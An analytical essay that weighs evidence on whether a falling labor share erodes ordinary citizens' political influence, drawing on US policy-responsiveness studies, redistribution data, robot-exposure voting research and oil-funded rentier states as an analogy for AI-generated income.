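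Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued. Litigation is a more obvious explanation than campaign money. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, but the administration justified the executive order by competition with China and might have issued it without the donation. Donors got some of the policy they wanted, but the evidence doesn't show that their donations were the reason.

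In May 2026, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found broad support in both parties for regulating AI in the abstract, but a partisan gap on specific economic measures. Almost no one named AI as the country's most important issue. Lobbies can more easily defeat majority opinion under these conditions, because legislators risk little by disappointing voters who aren't paying attention. By November, two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. A data center needs land and power in a particular town, so that town's voters can block it there, although the company can look elsewhere.

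Some wealthy donors were on the same side as public opinion, since Public First's money also came from the industry. Its backers may want safety rules for their own sake. But in the model of Cowgill and colleagues, a company can also gain from regulation that keeps competitors out, and a large laboratory can afford audits that a small rival can't. Workers had some influence as well. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid heavy pushback from OpenAI's employees. This influence fits Iversen and Soskice's point about firms that depend on skilled people, and it doesn't require those people to own the firm.

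The next Congress will be a harder test of the networks' influence on policy. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill she wrote with Obernolte so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, so opponents of regulation can block such a law with 41 senators. Opponents of a weak federal standard can block one in the same way.

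## Whether the labor share and political responsiveness move together

The affluent already had an advantage in American policy before the US labor share had fallen much, so the fall can't have created that advantage, though it could have widened it. To find out, researchers need to compare the labor share with estimates of the advantage in different periods.

### The record since the 1960s

Gilens extended his data to years before and after his main period of 1981 to 2002. *Affluence & Influence* (Gilens, 2024), a slide presentation on his 2012 book, compares presidencies from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush. The gap in influence was small under Johnson, larger under Reagan and Clinton, and smaller again under Bush, according to *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* (Kenworthy, 2026), a review of research on money and political power.

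| Period | US labor share (nonfarm business) | The affluent's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1960s | No lasting fall yet | Small, because policy followed no income group closely |
| Reagan and Clinton, 1980s and 1990s | About 64 percent at the start of 2000, one point below the early 1950s | Larger |
| Bush, 2001–2002 | Starting its long fall | Small, because policy followed every group |
| Bush, 2005–2006 | Still falling | Small, because policy followed no group closely |

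If the labor share drove the gap, the gap should have stayed about the same from Johnson to Clinton and widened under Bush. It did roughly the opposite. Employee pay as a share of domestic income fits the argument a little better, because it peaked around 1970, soon after Johnson left office, but it doesn't explain the Bush years either.

In a blog post, *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 2 of 3)*, Gilens (2012) argues that the swings occur because parties pursue the goals of their core supporters and allied interest groups when their hold on power is secure, and follow the public when elections are close. Johnson's Democrats, who dominated Congress, passed popular laws such as Medicare, but also measures most Americans opposed, including much of the war on poverty, immigration reform and a tax surcharge for the Vietnam War. Bush took office after a nearly tied election with an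 evenly divided Congress, and his early policies, including tax cuts and a Medicare drug benefit, were popular with rich and poor alike. Responsiveness collapsed after the 2004 election gave Republicans control of both branches.

The slides show how large that collapse was. These coefficients cover all proposals, with each income group tested alone.

| Bush years | Proposals | Poor | Middle | Affluent |
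|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 251 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 2005–2006 | 188 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2001–2002, without defense and terrorism | 193 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 2005–2006, without defense and terrorism | 147 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

The coefficient for the middle fell by almost three quarters in four years. The labor share would have fallen by less than two percentage points over those four years at its average pace between 2000 and 2017. Ordinary politics can therefore change responsiveness much faster than the labor share changes, which would make any effect of the labor share hard to detect.

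The gap between income groups is also a poor guide to decoupling by itself. It was small both in 2001–2002, when policy followed the preferences of all income groups, and in 2005–2006, when it followed those of none of them. Detecting decoupling therefore requires looking at the coefficients for the poor and the middle as well as the gap.

Elections had a similar effect. On proposals where income groups disagreed, the poor and the middle had coefficients of about zero in years without a federal election, against 0.44 for the affluent. In presidential election years the coefficients were 0.54 for the poor, 0.63 for the middle and 1.10 for the affluent. Gilens describes policy in those years as following richer and poorer citizens more equally. The ratio was more equal, with the poor's coefficient rising to about half the affluent's, but the difference between the two was no smaller, at 0.46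 in years without a federal election and 0.56 in presidential years.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. First, some of the estimates use only proposals on which the groups disagreed, so Enns's objection about Simpson's paradox applies to them. Second, the measure scores governments on how closely they follow polls. A response to Gilens in Boston Review pointed out that by this standard the productive Johnson administration was out of touch with everyone, while Bush's first term was a high point, and questioned whether anyone should want more of this kind of responsiveness. Medicare and the Voting Rights Act probably did more for poorer Americans than anything in 2001 or 2002, so a government can serve people even when its overall record matches public opinion poorly.

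Few other studies have examined the trend. Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka studied the period from 1972 to 2008 with a method like Gilens's, though for a small set of policies, and found no sign that policy increasingly favored people with higher incomes. Gilens himself was tentative in claiming that the inequality had grown.

The best evidence of a widening gap in responsiveness is still the pooled study of four northern European countries, where the affluent's advantage seemed to grow after 1998. In *Unequal Democracies* (2024), published in the American Political Science Association newsletter Democracy and Autocracy, the study's senior researcher Jonas Pontusson attributes this partly to mainstream left parties retreating from redistribution. But the labor share was probably stable in most of these countries, so the gap may have widened without a fall in the share. Researchers haven't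 shown that it widened where the share fell.

### Why matching trends would prove little

If an update of Gilens's data to 2026 showed that the affluent's advantage had grown steadily since 2000, that advantage would correlate strongly with the labor share, which fell over the same years. The correlation would not by itself show that the two are linked, because any two straight-line trends have a correlation of 1 or −1, whatever caused them.

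Unrelated series can appear related even when neither follows a straight line. In 1974 the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random series, each of which wandered up or down from its last value. A standard test found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs, when it should have done so in one in twenty. The usual remedy is to compare year-to-year changes instead of levels. But annual changes in the labor share are often smaller than the half-point revisions to it, and annual changes in responsiveness are mostly noise.

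There are also far fewer observations than the size of the dataset suggests. Gilens has 1,779 proposals, but every proposal in a given year shares one national labor share, so they provide a lot of evidence about responsiveness but very little about its relationship to the labor share. With only four presidencies, the correlation between the two has to exceed 0.95 to pass a standard significance test. Even if ranking the presidencies by labor share gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by gap, chance alone would produce that result one time in 24.

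Each of the four estimates is itself uncertain. On proposals where the rich and poor disagree, the affluent's coefficient in the slides is 0.54 (his book has 0.46), with a standard error of 0.10. A presidency that supplied a quarter of the proposals would have a standard error twice as large, or 0.20. For the difference between two such presidencies,

standard error = √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28

so the coefficient would have to change by about 0.55 before a test could detect it. The affluent's influence could rise by half between two periods and leave no statistically significant trace. Gilens did find some significant changes, for example between Johnson and Clinton, but only because the swings were very large.

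### Whether governments made up the difference

Most people value political influence for what it gets them, so one way around the trouble with opinion surveys is to ask whether governments kept transferring money to ordinary people as market incomes became less equal. *The Democratic State and Redistribution* (Elkjær and Iversen 2022) examines this question for 17 rich democracies, mostly from 1980 to 2016.

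They divide society into the poor (the bottom fifth), the middle (the middle fifth) and the rich (the top 1 percent). In their theory, the middle class usually decides policy because neither of the other groups can form a majority without it. It taxes the rich and spends most of the money on itself. If the rich gain power as they gain income, they should be able to reduce the share of their income they hand over. The table illustrates the test with invented numbers, and the middle starts with a market income of 50.

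| | At first | The rich earn more | The rich earn more and get a tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market income of the rich | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Tax rate on the rich | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Transfer to the middle | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Transfer as a share of what the rich keep | 11% | 11% | 6% |
| Transfer as a share of the middle's final income | 29% | 38% | 26% |

A constant rate for the rich and a rising rate for the middle would suggest that the middle has kept its power, while a falling rate for the rich would suggest that money has bought influence.

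The income data come from the World Inequality Database, which combines surveys, tax returns and national accounts. It counts companies' retained profits as income of their owners, so a shift from pay to profits appears as higher income at the top. This makes it more useful for this question than ordinary household surveys, although Elkjær and Iversen don't use the labor share itself.

Before taxes and transfers, inequality grew almost everywhere. The table converts their averages into changes between 1980 and 2016, as percentages of national income.

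| | Bottom fifth | Middle fifth | Top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before taxes and transfers | almost −1 | −1.1 | +2.8 |
| Net cash transfers | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Net transfers including public services | +0.9 | +0.6 | −1.4 |

As the theory predicts, the rich paid a roughly constant share of their final income in net cash transfers. Once public services are counted, the share they paid rose. In regressions that follow each country over time, the cash rate paid by the rich didn't change when inequality at the top rose, and transfers to the middle increased. Countries that opened their capital markets didn't tax the rich less. In Europe, the final incomes of the poor and the middle grew within about 5 percent of the average.

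This is the strongest evidence against the claim that rich democracies have stopped serving ordinary people, but the table shows that it depends on public services. Cash offset less than a fifth of what the middle lost. With health care, schools and other services included, governments offset a little over half. The middle can still come out within 5 percent of average growth because the remaining loss is only about half a percentage point of national income, and the group receives some 18 percent of that income.

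Nobody knows how much a public service is worth to each person who might use it, so Elkjær and Iversen assign everyone an equal amount, which fits an OECD estimate for 2007. As a check, they also assumed that only health spending is shared equally and that other services go to people in proportion to their income. This lowered their estimate of redistribution, but the trend was similar. Neither version corrects for national accounts valuing most public services at cost, so if hospitals become more expensive without treating patients any better, measured redistribution rises.

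Another problem is that a stable transfer rate could reflect old tax codes as well as a powerful middle class. In the invented example, the transfer to the middle rose by half when the rich earned more at the same tax rate, without any new law. Elkjær and Iversen reply that richer people find new ways to avoid taxes, so governments have to keep closing loopholes just to hold the rate steady, and that every country in their sample reformed its taxes several times. That is plausible, but they track the results of the reforms and not who wanted them, so they show something closer to congruence with people's interests than responsiveness to their wishes.

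Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson dispute the finding, arguing that governments either failed to respond to rising market inequality or made it worse. In household surveys, taxes and transfers offset only part of the increase before the 2008 financial crisis. From 2007 to 2019, inequality before taxes grew little, if at all, while inequality after taxes kept rising in most countries.

Elkjær replies in the same Democracy and Autocracy issue that such surveys miss most income at the very top, leave out public services, and usually cover only people of working age. More than one in six people in OECD countries is now 65 or older, and many of them depend on the state. Both sides could be right about what they measure, since governments may have become less generous to workers with cash while spending more on health care and the old. That would be a mixed result for the argument about labor. Old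 people receive these benefits without working, which suggests that being needed as workers isn't the only reason democracies take care of people.

The United States is the exception on every version of the measure. Its economy grew 77 percent per person between 1980 and 2016, while the final incomes of the middle grew 56 percent and those of the bottom fifth grew 33 percent. If only health spending is treated as shared equally, the bottom fifth gained 13 percent.

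The United States thus had the clearest fall in its labor share and also did the least to compensate its poorer citizens. A single case can't show whether the two are connected, because the United States is unusual in other ways. Its Senate gives thinly populated states extra weight, a minority can block a law at many points, the business lobby is unusually strong, and the country has a long history of racial conflict over welfare. Elkjær and Iversen offer these features as possible reasons for the exception, but call this conjecture. American income inequality also began to rise around 1980, two decades before most of the fall in the labor share, so much of the inequality that government failed to offset must have arisen among people who work for pay.

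### Why American democracy didn't slow inequality

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2010 that American inequality grew because of politics. Business organized itself in the 1970s, and the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982. Congress then cut taxes at the top and loosened financial rules. Just as important, it often did nothing, and old laws on unions, pay and finance lost their effect as the economy changed. Hacker and Pierson call this drift, and surveys about proposed changes can't capture it.

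Adam Bonica, Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal offered several explanations in *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* (2013). Both major US parties had become friendlier to free markets, growing wealth had made many voters less interested in social insurance, gridlock and gerrymandering had made politicians less accountable, and the rich had more money to spend on politics. Many poor people also can't or don't vote. If the poorest 20 of 100 adults don't vote, either because they are immigrants without citizenship or because they stay home, the median voter is around the 60th poorest adult instead of the 50th, and wants less redistribution. A government that followed the median voter exactly could therefore still neglect the poor.

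Several of these explanations involve no change in how much the economy needs workers. Campaign money does seem connected to the concentration of income. The top 0.01 percent of donors supplied about 10 percent of campaign contributions in the early 1980s and 50 percent in 2024, according to data Kenworthy cites. But he doubts that this greatly increased the influence of the rich. Democrats have raised about as much as Republicans since the late 1990s, and money in politics probably has diminishing returns. If the rich already had all the influence money could buy by the late 1970s, doubling their fortunes would add little.

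Kenworthy's evidence is that policy didn't follow inequality closely:

- Congress made the big cuts in top income tax rates in 1981 and 1986, when inequality was still near its low point. The top 1 percent paid a slightly higher share of income in federal tax in the 2010s than in the 1980s.
- Union membership began to decline in the 1950s. Since 1979, it hasn't fallen further in countries where the top 1 percent gained more.
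- Across US states, the correlation between the top 1 percent's share of income and their state and local tax rate is −0.03, or practically nothing. In California, that share rose from 10 to 24 percent between 1979 and 2015, yet the state has the second-highest effective tax rate on the top 1 percent.

The comparison of states is weaker evidence than it looks, because high earners cluster in big cities, and states with big cities tend to elect Democrats, who raise taxes on high earners. The timing of the tax cuts is stronger evidence against the idea that inequality came first.

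Hacker and Pierson think politics came first, and on their account the labor share can keep falling while political responsiveness stays the same. Suppose business gained an advantage around 1980 and kept it, and each two-year Congress since then has passed, or failed to update, enough laws to lower the labor share by 0.3 percentage points. Over ten Congresses the share falls by 3 points, while the gap in influence doesn't change. Someone who checked only whether the two moved together would wrongly conclude that they are unrelated. Kenworthy notes that Hacker and Pierson found no rise over time in how often the rich and business won, which fits this version of their account.

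### From politics to the labor share

There is direct evidence that political decisions affect workers' share. Gabriele Ciminelli, Romain Duval and Davide Furceri studied laws that made it easier to dismiss permanent employees in 26 advanced economies between 1970 and 2015. They followed the labor share after each reform and compared industries within the same country. The share fell more in industries that naturally hire and fire a lot, as expected if the reforms mattered, because job protection restricts those industries most. They roughly estimate that the reforms explain about 15 percent of the average decline. For the OECD's median country, where the share fell 4.4 percentage points between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, that would be about 0.7 points.

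Comparing industries rules out the possibility that a recession lowered the labor share everywhere just as the government passed the law. It doesn't show whether voters wanted the reforms. If they did, a democracy lowered the labor share on purpose, perhaps to create jobs.

Dani Rodrik's *Democracies Pay Higher Wages* (1999) compared countries over time and found that more democratic ones paid higher manufacturing wages at the same level of productivity. He estimated that wages in a country like Mexico would rise by 10 to 40 percent if it became as democratic as the United States. With productivity unchanged, a 10 percent rise in wages would lift a labor share of 40 percent to 44 percent. Marta Guerriero later also linked the labor share itself to democracy. Elkjær and Iversen found something similar within rich democracies, where left-wing governments reduced inequality even before taxes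 and transfers.

All of this makes a correlation between the labor share and the quality of democracy hard to interpret. For example, Mondal, Das and Jha (2025), in *Economic Structure and Democracy*, used the labor share to predict scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index. Across 101 countries, using averages for the 2010s, each additional percentage point of labor share was associated with a score 0.05 to 0.10 points higher, after controlling for development, inequality and other factors. If this relationship were causal, the eleven-point fall in the US labor share would lower the country's score by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

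This estimate is not a reliable measure of the labor share's effect on democracy. It mostly compares different kinds of countries, and Rodrik's work gives a good reason to expect democracies to have higher labor shares even if the labor share has no effect on democracy. When Mondal and colleagues instead used a model that accounts for each country's earlier democracy score, the labor share's coefficient fell to between 0.007 and 0.022 and was not statistically significant in any version. They nevertheless describe the effect as significant in their conclusion. They also found a significant link in a sample of 15 large economies, but changes within countries explained little there. The index measures elections and civil liberties, so even a solid result would not show whether governments listen to poorer voters.

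### From lost work to votes

Research on robots provides cleaner evidence that economic losses change politics. These studies usually calculate how exposed each region is to robots from the industries it started with. If a country adds 10 robots per thousand workers in car factories and 1 per thousand in textiles, a region with 20 percent of its workers in cars and 10 percent in textiles has an exposure of

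0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.1 robots per thousand workers

A region's voters did not influence how fast car factories elsewhere adopted robots, so a link between the region's exposure to robots and its later votes is probably caused by the robots and not by local politics.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that regions of Western Europe more exposed to robots moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if robots had not spread in the years before. The second claim needs more caution, because the vote in those states was so close that almost any influence could have decided it. Gallego and Kurer's 2022 review of this literature also covers people who gain from technology. In Britain, educated workers in industries that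 adopted digital technology earned more and became more likely to vote, and to vote Conservative.

These results do not fit well with the idea that workers have lost political influence. Workers in declining regions helped elect a president and brought new parties into parliaments. In return, they often got tariffs or tighter immigration rules, but seldom a larger share of income. Automation could therefore make policy more responsive to these workers on some issues while their economic position gets worse.

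Workers who feel threatened by AI may care about losing more than pay. *What is Work For?* surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Overall, workers who mainly value their job for its pay were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most in favor of redistribution. But the link between expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry and being pessimistic about politics, or believing the system is "rigged", was strongest among workers who value their work for its purpose, company or status. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether fear of AI caused the pessimism or pessimists are more likely to expect harm from AI.

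Working-class people also felt they lacked a political voice before the labor share fell. Rennwald and Pontusson found this feeling in several democracies in the early 1970s, when unions were strong in much of Europe.

If frustrated voters choose leaders who weaken courts, the press or elections, the damage goes beyond responsiveness. Rau and Stokes linked inequality to this kind of erosion and found that wealth and a long democratic history don't make a very unequal country safe. Kenworthy is less worried, because democracies with an average income above $10,000 per person have almost never collapsed. The two claims are compatible, because an elected leader can intimidate newspapers and tilt the electoral rules for years while the country still holds elections.

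Rau and Stokes's finding is about income inequality, not the labor share. Causation could also run both ways, since a government that has weakened its opposition can more easily favor its friends.

### A study that could settle the question

Kenworthy describes an ideal dataset for studying unequal influence. It would start from everything the government considered doing, rather than only the policies pollsters asked about. Paul Burstein has shown that this is feasible on a small scale by drawing a random sample of 60 policy proposals from the 1989–90 Congress and tracing them through 417 bills. The ideal dataset would cover decades, include executive orders and the enforcement of laws, give more weight to the policies people care about most, and record the views of the very rich.

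Even that would yield only one national labor share per year. To learn whether the labor share matters, researchers would need many places where it changed by different amounts for reasons unrelated to local politics. American states are the obvious candidates. A study could use exposure to robots to predict how far the labor share fell in each state, then test whether policy became less responsive to poorer residents in the states with the largest predicted falls. It would also have to check whether workers lost influence before the labor share fell, as Jacobs and Zamparelli's theory predicts. Fifty states over several periods would give a few hundred observations, though neighboring states are not fully independent.

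Most of the necessary data exist. Researchers can calculate labor shares by state from government statistics, and Farber and colleagues did similar work going back to 1929. The Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, has questioned tens of thousands of Americans in each election year since 2006. With 50,000 respondents, an average state has about 1,000, of whom 200 are in the poorest fifth. That is enough to measure the poorest fifth's support for a policy to within about 7 points, though less precisely in small states. The method would still have a weakness. Robots also change votes directly, as the studies above show, so a change in responsiveness might come from new parties in power rather than from the lower labor share.

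The biggest gap in the data remains the views of the richest 1 percent. An average state's sample would include about ten of them, so the estimate of their support would have a margin of error of around 31 points. Researchers would need to survey wealthy people separately over many years, and they cannot go back and ask what those people wanted in 2000.

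## Evidence from states funded by oil and other resource income

Even an ideal study of American states could only compare labor shares of roughly 50 or 60 percent. No rich democracy has ever had a share near zero, the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The closest real cases are rentier states, especially those funded by oil. A small workforce can run an oil field, and the proceeds can fund the government whether or not most of the population does any useful work.

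### The theory of the rentier state

In economics, rent is income above the cost of production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $60, the rent is $50. In *The Rentier State* (1987), edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi used "rentier state" for countries where foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it while the rest distribute or spend it. Luciani contrasted states that have to tax production at home with states that can hand out money from abroad.

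*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) separates the theory into testable parts. A government with enough oil money taxes people lightly or not at all, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also use the money to buy loyalty with public jobs and subsidies, and to keep independent groups from forming. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, the political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made rulers less accountable to the traditional merchant class.

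A numerical example shows the effect on a ruler's incentives. Suppose a state taxes wages at 30 percent, and a school program would raise wages by 10 percent. If wages are 60 out of a national income of 100, the program raises tax revenue by 1.8 a year. If oil provides most of the income and wages are only 10, it raises revenue by 0.3. A program that costs 1 a year pays for itself in the first country and loses money in the second.

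Some specialists don't accept the link between taxes and representation. John Waterbury argued that heavy taxation in the Middle East has led to revolts, especially in the countryside, but not to demands for democracy. If he is right, the absence of taxes can't explain much of the region's lack of democracy.

### What Ross found

Ross's regression predicts the democracy scores, from 0 to 10, of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It uses each state's fuel exports as a percentage of GDP five years earlier and controls for its previous score, average income, Muslim population and OECD membership. Each extra percentage point of fuel exports lowers the predicted score by 0.035 points. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46 percent of GDP in 1995, the reduction is about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits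 the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

To find out why oil mattered, Ross added a measure of each possible mechanism and checked how much the oil coefficient shrank. It shrank by 17 percent when he added the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on income, profits, goods and services. Adding government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 percent. These measures are crude and the samples differ, but even if the three effects don't overlap, they explain less than a third of the link between oil and democracy. The tax effect also disappeared when Ross allowed two or three years for taxes to affect democracy. So his evidence that oil hinders democracy is stronger than his evidence that it does so by making taxes unnecessary.

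The main result has weaknesses too. Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and when Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Adding a variable for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula to his main regression cut the estimated effect by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant.

### The dispute over long-run data

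Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) mainly compared countries with their own past, using data that go back as far as 1800. In their main regression, which covers 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. Among 53 countries that rely on oil or minerals, they found only eight in which resources might have harmed democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed these data and argued that Haber and Menaldo had made two mistakes. One was that they didn't compare the 53 countries with countries that lack resources. Suppose oil states rise from 30 to 38 on a 100-point democracy scale while other countries rise from 40 to 65. The oil states have become more democratic, but the gap between them and the other countries has grown from 10 points to 27.

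The other mistake was to assume that oil had the same effect for two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced at least $100 of oil per person a year (in 2007 dollars). Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled most of the industry outside the West and kept much of the rent. Governments then nationalized the companies' assets or forced them to accept terms more favorable to the governments. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

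The data fit this account reasonably well. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. The difference also appears in regressions that compare each country with its own past, where Ross's original result did not hold.

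The estimated size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 with a break in 1980, and by 4.7 points with a break in 1984. Even if oil matters only in dictatorships after 1984, Andersen and Ross calculate that it explains about 4.5 percent of the changes in those countries' scores. They also can't prove that nationalization was the cause, because oil prices rose sharply in the same decade and governments would have had much more money even under the old contracts.

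Later work has mostly supported them on the recent period. Lall (2017) used multiple imputation, which fills gaps in the data with several plausible values instead of dropping incomplete records, and also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalizations. But *Correcting the Resource Curse* describes research suggesting that survivorship bias can produce a false link between oil and dictatorship. If oil helped some small Arabian monarchies stay independent while larger states absorbed their neighbors without oil, the data would include the monarchies with oil but not those without it. Oil would then seem to preserve autocracy even if it had only helped these monarchies stay independent.

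According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found the opposite pattern in Latin America, where oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors and dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize. Dunning argues that oil money lets a government pay for social programs without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. This is close to the theory Garfinkel borrowed from Acemoglu and Robinson. Dunning's explanation would apply to AI only if the people who fear redistribution did not own the AI companies.

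There is evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive, but Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. That average can hide individual failures such as Venezuela, a democracy from 1958, which lost its democratic institutions in this century while it depended on oil income. Still, the statistical evidence from oil states is weakest for established democracies, which are the countries the argument about the labor share concerns.

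### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Many scholars think the effect of oil depends on the institutions a country had before it found the oil. Norway became a parliamentary democracy in 1884 and gave all adults the vote in 1913, decades before it found its first major oil field in 1969. Parliament decided how to tax the oil companies and later put the proceeds in a national investment fund. *Resolving the automation paradox* observes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labor shares and poor records of democratic freedom, and gives Norway as a counterexample because the fund plausibly benefits most citizens.

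When Saudi Arabia found oil in 1938, it was an absolute monarchy with no parliament that could claim the money. That same year, Kuwait's merchants forced their ruler to accept an elected council, years before the country exported any oil. The council lasted only months, but Kuwait later had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, until the emir suspended it in 2024. The earlier bargaining seems to have had a lasting effect in Kuwait, though not one strong enough to bind the ruler.

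Norway shows that a democracy can receive large oil revenues without losing its institutions. In the four-country study described earlier, policy leaned toward the affluent in Norway, but also in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have little or no oil.

| Country | Fuel exports as a share of GDP, mid-1990s |
|---|---|
| Kuwait | 46% |
| Saudi Arabia | 34% |
| Qatar | 34% |
| Venezuela | 19% |
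| Norway | 13% |

Norway is a weak counterexample to the argument about labor, however, because its government still needs its people. Most Norwegian adults work outside the oil industry, and their taxes pay for most government spending. Norway isn't a rentier state by Beblawi's definition. It therefore can't show what would happen to an old democracy whose citizens no longer produced much of value.

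The Gulf monarchies are a better test, because citizens there do little of the work that produces the country's income. Foreigners make up most of the workforce, and in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates they outnumber citizens several times over. Yet the rulers provide their citizens with free schools and health care, which the revenue calculation above would not predict. These states may have much policy congruence but very little responsiveness.

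One reason is that the rulers still need their citizens to stay quiet. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits. Bahrain, which has much less oil per citizen, put down mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. This resembles the choice between public goods and repression in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but here the wealthier government relied more on money. Two cases can't refute the model, especially since Bahrain's Sunni rulers govern a largely Shia population and Saudi Arabia also represses its opponents. But they suggest that growing wealth doesn't always make force the cheaper option.

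### How far AI income resembles oil income

AI income could resemble oil income in that few people would produce it. If a handful of companies with small staffs earned much of a country's income, the government could raise its revenue by dealing with a few executives instead of persuading millions of people to pay tax. Gulf economies also depend on workers who have no vote, as an economy that ran on AI would.

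The labor argument depends on how many people the government needs to collect from, and in that respect a profit tax on five AI companies is closer to an oil royalty than to an income tax. Standard measures of revenue would not show this resemblance. Ross counted taxes on profits as a sign of a government that depends on its people, and Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal (2018) divided revenue into tax and non-tax income to study democracy. Both studies would count taxes on AI companies as tax revenue, even if ordinary people paid almost nothing.

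Evidence from oil states may give too favorable a picture of the future. A Gulf ruler still has to keep soldiers, police and officials loyal, and many of them have relatives among the people they control. The automated forces that Kulveit and colleagues fear would remove the need for their loyalty. The Gulf's free schools and clinics are therefore weak evidence that rulers would treat citizens well if they didn't need them for anything.

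Another difference is more reassuring. Oil exporters sell mainly to foreigners, so a Gulf government can prosper even if its own citizens are too poor to buy anything. AI companies also sell to customers at home, so they have a collective interest in people there having money to spend. However, *The AI Layoff Trap* shows that no single firm has much reason to act on that interest. The interest would also fade if AI companies came to sell mostly to one another or to governments.

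Oil production eventually declines, and *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) reports that countries tend to become more democratic when it does. A country funded by AI income would face no equivalent geological limit, so its citizens couldn't count on that income running out.

The largest difference between oil and AI is ownership. Oil fields can't be moved abroad, which is why Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78 percent and why other governments could seize the fields in the 1970s. AI companies are private, and they can more easily move their profits, patents and new data centers abroad, though not their existing data centers. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to hinder democracy only when governments took control of the money. If private owners keep most of the income from AI, the economy would be more like the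 oil industry before nationalization, and the rentier effect might be weak. Workers could still lose influence, but mainly to owners who lobby and threaten to invest elsewhere, rather than to a government rich enough to ignore the public.

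## What the evidence can and cannot show about AI

Oil states show how governments behave when they need few of their citizens, but most of these states were never democracies. In rich democracies, most working-age adults still earn their living from work, so data from those countries do not directly show how a democracy behaves when it needs few of its citizens.

### Beyond the range of the data

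The US labor share has fallen 12 percentage points from 65 percent since the early 1950s, less than a fifth of the way to zero.

Suppose researchers solved every measurement problem and found that ordinary citizens lose half a point of influence, on a 100-point scale, for each point that labor share falls. Their influence would have fallen from 100 to 94 so far. If that trend continued, they would still have about 68 points at a labor share of zero. But the same data would fit two other possibilities, which differ from this one only at labor shares that no rich democracy has reached. Influence could fall almost to nothing once machines can do strikers' work, or the right to vote could keep it at 94 whatever happens to pay.

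A steep slope would be no easier to extrapolate. If influence had dropped from 100 to 80, a straight line would put it at zero while the labor share was still 5 percent. But the decline of unions might have caused the drop, and that decline can't go much further in the American private sector, where few workers still belong to one.

Relationships like this can also change suddenly. If Andersen and Ross are right, someone who had studied oil states up to 1970 would have concluded, correctly for that period, that oil hardly mattered to democracy.

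### How little skewed policy proves

Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one theory than under its rival. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds afterward = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that decoupling has begun. The rival theory is that policy has always favored the affluent and nothing has changed. Skewed policy would be very likely if decoupling had begun, say 90 percent, and almost as likely under the rival theory, say 80 percent. Observing skewed policy therefore raises the odds by a factor of only 1.125, and the 20 percent becomes about 22 percent.

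Other observations would differ more between the theories. The table starts from 20 percent each time, again with invented probabilities.

| Observation | Chance if decoupling has begun | Chance under long-standing inequality alone | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy favors the affluent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Policy favors the affluent where the labor share hasn't fallen | 0.6 | 0.8 | 16% |
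| Aid per displaced worker shrinks although most voters want more | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38% |
| Poorer citizens lose influence after robots lower the labor share in their state | 0.6 | 0.15 | 50% |

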